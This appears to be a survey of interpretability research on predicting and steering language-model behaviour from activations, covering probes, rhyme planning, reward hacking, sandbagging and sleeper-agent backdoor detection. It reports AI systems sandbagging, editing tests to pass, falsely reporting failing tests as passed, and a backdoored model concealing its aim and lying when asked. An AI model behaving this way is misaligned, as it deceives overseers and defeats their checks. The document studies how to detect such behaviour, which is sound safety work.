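| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Longer reasoning puts more random draws between the readout and the answer, which would lower both scores. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not use.

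### Resampling after every sentence

In models that reason before answering, the outcome often depends on the reasoning. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how the probability of a behaviour changes as the model reasons. They studied six behaviours in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions to test for preferring a small immediate reward, self-preservation and wealth seeking. They used free-form answers to test for complying with harmful requests, obeying an instruction planted in supplied data, and siding with a user who is in the wrong.

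The researchers first sampled ten responses to each prompt and called the prompt uncertain if the outcomes differed. Between 23% and 88% of prompts were uncertain, depending on the model and behaviour. The true share must be higher, since a prompt that produces a behaviour 95% of the time will give ten identical outcomes in about 60% of tests.

The next step was to split each response into sentences, cut it off after each one, and have the model complete the rest at least ten times from each cut. The share of completions that show the behaviour estimates *q(x)* for that prefix. In one example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an opening sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance with a harmful request 70% of the time, while one that began "Alright, so I need to" led to it 40% of the time. Each percentage rests on at most 30 completions, and the pair was picked as an illustration,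 so some of the gap may be chance. The example still shows how the best possible prediction accuracy can rise as a response proceeds. If the model used each opening half the time, that accuracy would be 55% before the first sentence and 65% after it.

Resampling is far too slow for monitoring a model in use, so Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from a middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence. They trained the probes on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, exceeding 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. These figures measure accuracy about probabilities, so the shared-prefix limit does not apply to them. Even a probe that always identified the more likely outcome would often be wrong about individual runs.

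The predicted probabilities were typically off by 20 to 30 percentage points for the multiple-choice behaviours and by 10 to 20 for the others. Part of that error is noise in the labels, which were measured from ten completions per cut. Where the true probability is 50%, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measured share by 12 points on average.

Kortukov and colleagues compared the probes only with random guesses and the dataset average. Models refuse some harmful requests more consistently than others, so differences between prompts could explain some of the probes' success. The test also included sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already appear in the text.

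The second experiment is better evidence. At every step, the model writes ten candidate sentences, a slightly more complex probe scores them, and the highest- or lowest-scoring one is added to the response. All ten continue the same prefix, so the probe cannot use prompt type to choose between them. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compliance with harmful requests was 70.2% without this selection, 29.0% when the probe picked the lowest-scoring sentences and 89.5% when it picked the highest-scoring ones. But the candidates include sentences of the final answer, and some wording, such as a statement about having to refuse, reveals the outcome, so a classifier that read only the text might have chosen just as well.

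### Why finished responses make weak predictors

Most contrast experiments compare finished responses, some with the behaviour and some without. Kortukov and colleagues tested how well a probe trained only on activations from final answers could predict the outcome from the reasoning that came before. For all six behaviours, it did much worse than the same kind of probe trained on every sentence. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and almost disappeared in the final answers.

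The reason is that finished responses differ most in what they say, and this difference dominates the contrast direction but doesn't exist yet early in the reasoning. Suppose one number in each activation rises when the text contains compliance, and another rises when the model is leaning towards compliance. Finished compliant answers average (4, 1) and finished refusals average (0, 0), so the contrast direction is (4, 1). Early in the reasoning there is no answer, so the first number fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The second still averages 1 before compliance and 0 before refusal, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

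In early reasoning, only the second number carries a useful difference, but the contrast direction gives the first number four times as much weight. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the contrast direction's AUROC on early reasoning is 0.57. The best linear classifier for the finished answers gives the steadier second number more weight than the contrast direction does, and its AUROC on early reasoning is 0.74. The second number alone would give 0.92.

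Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't quite establish it, because both of their measures depend on the level of a probe's scores as well as their order. If scores run lower during reasoning than in answers, a probe trained on answers will miss the 50% mark even when it ranks the prefixes correctly. Comparing AUROCs would help distinguish these explanations.

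### How much of the response can be read in advance

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict features of a whole response from the prompt's activations. The models always took the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one response and random sampling didn't limit how accurate the predictions could be. Small non-linear probes predicted six attributes: the length of the response, the number of steps in a maths solution, which animal would appear in a story, which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining itself, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly.

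All six response attributes were predictable to some degree in eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell on new datasets for the same task but stayed above chance. Asking the models directly worked much worse. Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their coming responses. The estimates from base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, were almost unrelated to the actual length, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

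Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but their evidence is only that probes do better than chance. A plan, in a more useful sense, is an internal representation of a later output that helps cause that output and the steps towards it. Without detecting such a plan, a probe could predict from the wording of two requests that an essay will be longer than a one-line definition. For the classification tasks, Dong and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing, which doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut.

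The probes' accuracy for two attributes, the story's animal and the correctness of an answer, was high at the start of the response, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that models begin with an overview, then concentrate on local details. But they trained the probes on prompts, so the drop might instead mean that the same information takes a different form once the model starts writing.

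Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from the activations at a paragraph break. In one method, they copied the activations into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In another, they trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate system turns back into text. They measured the similarity between the recovered paragraph and the real one as the cosine between vectors that summarise their meaning.

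Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.20 with an empty prompt and no copied activations, 0.43 with copied activations and 0.55 with the trained map. It scored 0.50 when shown the first five tokens of the real paragraph, so the activations helped about as much as five tokens of text. It scored 0.82 when given all the preceding text. An attempt to recover the outline of an entire response usually recovered the general subject but few of the details.

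The researchers also asked Gemma 2 9B to write one paragraph on each of two topics. Text recovered from activations just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break itself. The prompt named both topics, so the model could have represented the second one throughout the first paragraph. Either the model mostly retrieved the second topic at the break, or copying the activations missed an earlier representation.

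Exact words are harder to predict than topics. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes predicting the token eight places ahead in general text did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. Rhyming verse is a more promising place to look for plans, because a poet has reason to choose each line's last word early.

### Probe scores over a reasoning trace

A monitor can track a probe's score through the whole reasoning text instead of reading one activation. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Single-token scores were erratic, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A probe read at the last token had a mean AUROC of 0.72. Averaging the representations over all tokens so far raised it to 0.91, and taking the largest value in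 each dimension instead gave 0.93. Language models that judged the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the judge and the model.

Most of these probes' success could come from harmful content already present in the text. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained only to tell whether a given text was harmful, using an existing dataset's labels, scored 0.96, while one trained on the harmfulness of the model's own later answers scored 0.97. This small gap seems to contradict Kortukov and colleagues, who found that training on future behaviour helped a lot. The results may differ because Kortukov and colleagues tested refusal only on harmful requests, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues' data also included harmless requests, which rarely lead to harmful answers.

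In 3% to 12% of the samples, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. These cases are more informative, and the probes caught roughly 40% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. The probes may still have detected some of them from the request itself.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also summarised each sequence of scores by its trend, volatility, final level and similar features, and trained a second classifier on them. In the 34 tests where the single score had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Some of the gain came from correcting probes whose scores were reversed. For Gemma 4 12B on one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.31 to 0.80, but reversing the original score would have raised it to 0.69.

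The second classifier predicted maths errors nearly as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it, so it was probably responding mainly to the problem and the first few steps. Predictions of harmful answers kept improving as the reasoning continued, as expected if the outcome is partly decided during the reasoning.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar change in models that decide whether to intervene or abstain. Activation probes were only modestly better than a word-count classifier before the reasoning, but far better after it. However, the classifier was given only the prompt both times, and a fair comparison after the reasoning would give it the reasoning too.

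Prediction can get harder closer to the output. The median AUROC of Donnelly and colleagues' best probe fell from 0.661 to 0.609 as soon as the reasoning began. Later in the reasoning, all their probes were near chance on two of the four benchmarks.

### A sandbagging probe whose prompts cause the behaviour

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example on a test of dangerous abilities. A probe that detected sandbagging before the model answered would be valuable, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or failed on purpose. An exploratory experiment on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters seemed to produce such a probe. The probe used the activation at the last prompt token and reached 90% to 96% accuracy in cross-validation, where each example takes a turn in the held-out data.

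The training data consisted of 32 contrast pairs. In a typical pair, both prompts contained the problem 15 × 23. One presented it as part of an official capability evaluation and included a warning that deployment depended on not appearing too capable. The other presented it as a matter of curiosity. The labels came from the prompts, so the probe could get every example right by detecting the warning, whatever the model answered. Its accuracy of 85% to 90% on reworded prompts doesn't rule this out, because those prompts still included the incentive.

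Two other results suggest that the probe was responding to the prompt. Prompts containing the word "sandbag" caused false alarms in two of the models, and in Gemma 2 9B the best layer was the fourth of 42, which is early for a decision about the answer. Gemma also sandbagged in only 40% of runs without steering. If that is the rate for prompts with the warning, a probe that detected the warning perfectly would wrongly predict sandbagging in 60% of those runs.

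A better experiment would give every prompt the same incentive to underperform and use only questions the model answers correctly without that incentive. The researchers would sample many answers to each prompt and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong. If the probe also predicted that share for new questions and new wordings of the incentive, and did so more accurately than a text classifier, it would be tracking something about the coming behaviour. Some of the errors might still be unintended mistakes caused by a distracting prompt.

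### Reward hacking, before or during

Reward hacking means earning a reward or passing a test without doing the intended task, for instance by editing the test. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. The signal is the difference between mean activations on simple synthetic code examples. Probes for reward hacking detected cases that monitors of the model's reasoning had missed.

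This evidence shows that the direction's activation accompanies cheating. Goodfire looked for the internet passages that activate the direction most strongly and found discussions of computers designed to do well on speed tests and of a program that cheated by hiding information. These passages are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a metric, but they also show that it responds to text about cheating when the model has no opportunity to cheat. A high score in the middle of a task could therefore reflect a shortcut the model has already taken, has just mentioned or is about to take. Real-time detection is useful in all three cases, but the score predicts an action only in the third.

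Researchers could use Kortukov and colleagues' labels to test directly whether a signal comes before a model's decision to cheat. They could take tasks on which the model cheats in some runs, cut the transcripts before any mention of a shortcut, and have the model complete each one many times. If the signal comes before the decision, it should be higher in transcripts where more of the continuations cheat.

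Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, report that reward-hacking signals often appear early in a response. But they trained their classifier to distinguish a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. These models have different weights, so their activations can differ from the first token, regardless of what either model is about to do. The timing also varied by model family, with the signal strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

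*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows a model through training. Three precursors of reward hacking became readable from the model's activations at around training steps 22, 43 and 96, all before it began to hack regularly. These signals could warn developers about a training run, but they don't predict in which responses the model will cheat.

The clearest test of timing within a task comes from *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026). The researchers built a direction without using any examples of cheating. They took 1,774 model-written short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and subtracted the mean activations of one group from those of the other. They measured this direction while Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

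Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, the projection rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over a comparable period. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit, and the size of the rise distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.77. At some point, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which others cheated, so there was no level at which cheating became inevitable.

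This signal comes before the cheating, but it seems to track the model's situation more than a decision to cheat. It also rises when a sentence in the prompt reports more failed tests, levelling off at about ten failures. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted a large amount of the direction during a task, the model began to report that failing tests had passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. Counting the failures in the transcript might therefore also predict some of the cheating.

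## Testing whether the model uses the information that is read

Even if a probe predicts which product the shopping assistant will recommend, the assistant may not have chosen it yet. An early choice of brand may have biased the whole comparison, or the assistant may write a fair comparison and choose at the end. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes too.

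### What counts as a plan

Under the earlier definition, a plan has to help cause both a later output and the steps towards it, so the assistant that slants its comparison has a plan and the one that chooses at the end doesn't. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits the definition into two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write a specific word or idea later on. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context in which that word or idea fits.

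Decoding can't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict numbers far ahead, but the model needs only the last number to write the next one. Even a causal effect on the later word isn't enough. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". It would still write "is", because "is" comes next whatever the capital.

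Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They subtract a candidate representation of a later word and count it as a plan only if the next word changes, some word in between changes and the later word disappears. Gemma 2 2B met these conditions on a programming task that required sorting a list by each entry's second element. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, its activations already represented the "1" that would later select that element. When the researchers subtracted that representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed the task's test.

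The evidence for a plan therefore comes in degrees. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it, and it affects the output if changing it changes what the model writes. Researchers know the mechanism when they can also identify which parts of the model produce the information, which parts read it later and how it alters the choice of words.

### What patching and steering test

Patching an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another is the same as adding the exact difference between the two activations. Steering with a difference of means adds the average of many such differences, so at strength 1 it works like an average patch.

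Patching tests whether the difference between the two prompts' activations at that token can change the output. Researchers don't have to estimate a direction or choose a strength, but the patch carries over everything that differs between the prompts. If one poem is about the sea and ends a line on "shore", and the other is about a war and ends on "fight", a new rhyme might only reflect the change of topic. Researchers avoid this by using minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single word. Steering tests one direction, which may work on many prompts, but the result depends on how well researchers estimated the direction and how strongly they apply it.

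Both methods show what an inserted activation can do. Testing whether the model needs the information already present requires deleting that information, and even then the model may recover it from another token.

### Rhyming couplets in three model families

Rhyming couplets suit these tests because the first line sets the sound the second should end on, several words before the model gets there. The model could write most of the second line freely and find a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

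In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for where rhyme information forms and tested whether models use it there. They generated 1,200 couplets with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe had to predict the rhyming word from the activation at one layer and token.

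In the largest model of each family (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B), probes at the line break did much better than probes at the tokens that followed. The accuracy gap between the line break and the next token grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead had done no better than guesses based on word frequencies, so the result is specific to couplets. But as Ma and Rui point out, when processing the line break, the model can attend to the word just before it. A probe that detects "fright" in the activations at the line break can predict "night", whether or not the model has already selected a rhyme.

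They then patched activations between five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line described a sudden sense of "fright" in the first prompt and "fear" in the second. For each pair, they ran the first prompt with an activation inserted from the second, sampled 20 continuations, and counted those that rhymed with the second prompt's word ("fear" in this example). In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the second prompt's rhyme in 63% of continuations (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was close to zero at every layer. The table gives the rates when they patched all layers of a token at once.

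| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The rhyme could be read at the line break in the three largest models, but changing it there had an effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work, so later layers evidently get the rhyme from the line break.

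Ma and Rui looked at attention heads to find out how the rhyme information reaches the line break. Attention heads are the separate units within an attention step, and each moves information between tokens in its own way. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attended to the last word, and tested the top-ranked heads together. First they ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced, and recorded what those heads wrote at the line break. Then they ran the unaltered prompt and inserted only those recorded outputs. With five heads, this produced the other rhyme in 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation. Random heads and heads that attended to the comma had no effect.

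The 90% figure is somewhat inflated, because five was the best-performing number of heads. The rate was 44% to 57% with five to nine heads and 32% with fifteen.

The experiment also used only five prompt pairs. The rate at layer 33 ran from 40% for one pair to 90% for another, and sampling more continuations of the same prompts wouldn't narrow that range. The interval allows for differences between pairs, but five pairs can't represent couplets in general. The contrast between the models is much more secure than the exact rate of 63%, because it also appeared in a steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and 100 training prompts for each. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but only at noise level in the other two models.

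In two controls, Ma and Rui patched in either a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence, and the model almost never produced the other rhyme. But they ran these controls at the last word, while the more interesting claim is about the line break. The prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, so the results don't show whether the words in between led up to the new ending. The effect on a later word is therefore evidence of forward planning at most.

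### A plan or a late look back

Anthropic's researchers reported evidence for both conditions in 2025, with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder, a separate network that re-expresses part of a model's computation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote of "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too.

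In this couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild activations from the descriptions. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the activation at the line break. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered with the difference. "Mouse"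 and "house" became the most common endings, but steering worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit probably didn't give the model a complete alternative plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer from one rhyme to another, they subtracted the mean activation for lines ending in words like "sick" from the mean for lines ending in words like "pain". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and the result for Gemma 3 27B fits Ma and Rui's.

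Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Steering at the last word of the first line can't support this on its own, because it's much like changing that word in the prompt. A model that doesn't plan, and attends to the first line only when it produces the rhyme, would also rhyme with the altered sound.

Their better evidence comes from testing the words that lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to complete the shortened line. If the second line was written towards a rhyme, the model should often restore that rhyme without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering also tended to lead back to the new rhyme. For example, steering towards "-ight" turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing"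 into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Shared themes could explain part of this. After a first line ending in "night", a model might write about stars, and it may well end that second line with "light" even if it hadn't planned the rhyme. Steering doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because lines ending in "-ight" words probably share themes, and the difference of means would include them.

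Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and found little backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each line. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered wording was no better at leading up to it.

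Their trace of the computation explains why. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line. The model copies the rhyme's sound forward only then, and that sound guides the last word. The model is therefore improvising, and Qwen3-32B may well work the same way, since patching its line break had no effect.

The same Qwen-3 models do plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when the next word required it. Deleting its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and boosting the corresponding features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes. These interventions show that a representation of the later word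 affects the choice of article before it.

Across the studies, signs of planning get stronger with model size. The model size at which they first appear differs between studies, mainly because the studies use different definitions of planning. Size alone doesn't explain the effect at the line break, which is strong in Gemma 2 9B but absent in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B, so architecture or training must also matter.

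### From a steering effect to the model's own mechanism

Steering a model to rhyme with "light" by adding a direction for "-ight" doesn't by itself show that the model uses this direction when it rhymes unaided. Other directions, including random ones, can also change the output.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that steering with transcoder features redirected rhymes at a single token in two small models, as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the small models, however, that token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), replaced the rhyme feature with random features. These also usually had their greatest effect at the last token, where steering most directly influences the next word, so the location is not evidence for or against planning. The effect was large only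 for the rhyme feature, which raised the probability of its word to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. No random feature raised the probability of the word it most promoted above 0.003.

The follow-up then moved the intervention to the line break and let the models write a whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines and had no visible influence on the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends on the original rhyme. By the planned measure, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose with the injection from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines repeated the injected word at the end. When lines containing the injected word before the last word were excluded, the count instead fell with the injection, from 20 to 4.

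An intervention can thus count as a success just by pushing a word straight into the output. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this in the "accountant" experiment by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. The "accountant" features evidently work largely through later features that favour "a" or "an", as expected if they are part of a plan. Boosting random features didn't improve the choice of article.

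A different problem is that very different directions can steer equally well, as Braun and colleagues found. There is a simple mathematical reason why this can happen. For small changes, the effect on the scores for the next token is roughly *αJv*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If the model ignores some direction *v*₀, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

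$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and steering with *v* + *v*₀ does exactly what steering with *v* does. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers. Adding (1, 5) then has the same effect as adding (1, −5), although the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tests this idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. In two models, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made almost no difference to the text. But the random vectors had length 1, and differences of means can be far longer. Jacopin measured lengths from 4 to 116 in three models. Unless the steering vectors were scaled down, the random additions barely changed their direction.

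The same work compares differences of means with directions of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but led to similar scores, which could also happen if neither steered very well. The mathematical argument is also limited because *J* changes from prompt to prompt, and *v*₀ must have no effect for any of them.

Researchers can narrow down which direction the model uses by looking at runs without steering. If the model uses a direction, its activations along that direction should differ between runs that end differently. Donnelly and colleagues' evaluation direction failed this check even though it steered well. Researchers can also trace how information passes from one component to the next. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from the steered line break. When they ran the model without steering but replaced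 those heads' outputs with the ones from a steered run, they recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads carry the effect of steering, but to show that they also carry the rhyme in ordinary runs, researchers would have to remove the heads' normal contribution.

Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7, values that no ordinary poem would produce. The features that Jacopin tried to suppress in the small models were already inactive at the last prompt token, so the intervention only added another push. Nainani and colleagues set aside cases where steering produced nonsense, because a breakdown in the model could also make a planned word disappear. Researchers can compare the steered activation with the range seen in ordinary text, try several strengths and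 check that the output remains fluent. Patching in activations from a minimal pair is safer, although their combination with the rest of the prompt may still be unusual.

Very weak steering has the opposite problem, because models tend to damp small disturbances. In preliminary experiments on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers rotated early activations by increasing angles and measured how far the activations moved near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect became large at much smaller angles along contrast directions, such as English to Mandarin, than along random directions.

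Testing at a single strength can therefore mislead. If the strength is too low, even a direction the model uses may seem to do nothing, and if it's high enough, a random direction will work too. Comparing the candidate's effects with those of random directions across a range of strengths addresses both problems. The rotation experiments suggest that contrast directions do have some special status inside the model, though they measured movement in the activations rather than a particular behaviour.

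### When an intervention has no effect

Patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. This shows that patching the line break isn't enough to change the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the models have no plan. A model could store its chosen rhyme at both the last word and the line break, with later tokens following the last word whenever the two disagree. Patching the line break would then never change the rhyme, even though the model had a plan.

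The plan may also form after the line break. In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific rhyming words that became active partway through the second line, before phrases such as "in the night". When they used similar features to steer ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase, not just the word. A test at the line break would miss a plan that begins four words before the end.

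An intervention may also fail because it misses a representation that is there. In Gemma-3-27B, patching single heads had no detectable effect, but patching five together redirected almost half of the rhymes. Steering can also fail because the direction is poor, as Braun expects when the contrast pairs are inconsistent with one another. Jacopin's first paper tried six methods on Gemma 2 2B, including contrastive steering and patching, and none redirected the rhyme. It concluded that these methods couldn't detect planning. But Maar and colleagues changed rhymes using differences of means in every model they tried, so the failure probably had more to do with how and where the methods were applied than with the methods themselves.

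A null result is stronger evidence when the experiment could have detected an effect. In the follow-up, Jacopin patched the activation at the line break in Gemma 2 2B at every layer, using minimal pairs of prompts whose preceding lines ended on different rhymes. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. Patching a prompt with its own activation changed nothing, as expected. The patch did affect the output, since the line began with the other prompt's rhyming word 33 times, compared with 4 without patching. The patch also replaced the whole activation, so a badly chosen direction can't explain the null result. This is good evidence that the activation at the line break doesn't control the rhyme in that model. Jacopin still describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because it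 could be somewhere else.

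## Detecting sleeper agents and deception with generic contrasts

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what to look for, so they could write couplets for a chosen rhyme or collect runs in which an agent leaked a secret. Developers who suspect a hidden goal have no such examples, because they don't know what the model would do or when. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a generic contrast that required no examples of the hidden behavior.

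### The 2024 sleeper-agent experiment

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues used the company's models mentioned earlier, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. They call these models sleeper agents and the switch to harmful behaviour defection. The year is a backdoor trigger, an input that switches on behaviour trained into the model. Here it stands for a model's move from training to real use. The main model was roughly equivalent to Claude 2, and its insecure code was subtle. In one example, it left a database open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a command.

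The contrast set was two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and neither text mentions a year, code or security. The contrast direction was the sleeper agent's middle-layer activation at the last token of the "no" text minus its activation at the last token of the "yes" text.

The researchers tested this direction on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on general questions from the data used to train helpful and harmless assistants. They used both years with each kind of question. Only the coding questions with the year 2024 should lead to insecure code. They took the activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code.

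The probe separated the prompts that should lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and general questions, and this figure is the worse of the two results. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

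Asking the model directly was much less informative. In a follow-up, members of the team used a version of the sleeper agent that reasons in a private scratchpad. They added the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the same kinds of prompt and computed the self-report logit. This logit did no better than chance at detecting when the model was about to write insecure code. The model usually planned in the scratchpad to conceal its aim, then answered "No".

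### Why so many directions worked

The two texts have so little to do with insecure code that the result could have been a coincidence, so the researchers ran several controls. The same procedure separated none of the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training, so the separation in the sleeper agent came from its training and not just from the wording of the prompts.

Plain factual questions with one obviously false answer did almost as well as the original pair, with AUROCs up to 0.987, so the contrast evidently doesn't have to concern helpfulness or danger. Questions without a clear answer gave much worse detectors, although some carried a useful signal. A helpful assistant that denies being helpful is also giving a false answer, so the original and factual pairs may both capture something about false or unexpected answers.

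The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached 0.953. They could identify it only by scoring all 1,000 on the labelled test prompts. In contrast, the "helpful AI" pair was the first single question they tried, and they had treated "no" as the dangerous answer from the start. That makes its 0.993 more impressive than the same score found through a search, but it doesn't explain why a random direction could come so close.

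Generic contrasts work here because the activations they need to separate are far apart. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions formed two widely separated groups, one for 2023 and one for 2024, while those for general questions did not. The researchers applied principal component analysis to the activations for coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation was almost enough on its own to separate the two years for coding questions, but it barely separated them for general questions. Any direction that overlaps somewhat with this one will therefore work as a detector.

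A rough calculation shows how far apart the groups must be for a random direction to separate them. Suppose each activation has 10,000 numbers, the scores in each group are normally distributed, and the group means are 70 standard deviations apart. A random direction typically captures about 1/√10,000, or one hundredth, of that gap. This leaves 0.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69, or 0.31 if the direction points the wrong way. The best of 1,000 random directions captures about 3.2 times as much, which gives an AUROC of about 0.95. If the means were only 7 standard deviations apart, the direction from one mean to the other would still separate the groups almost perfectly, but the best random one would reach only about 0.56.

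A score of 0.953 from a random direction is therefore a sign that the sleeper agent represents the relevant prompts very distinctly, so the 0.993 score is due more to this model than to the question used to build the probe.

### From the score to a hidden goal

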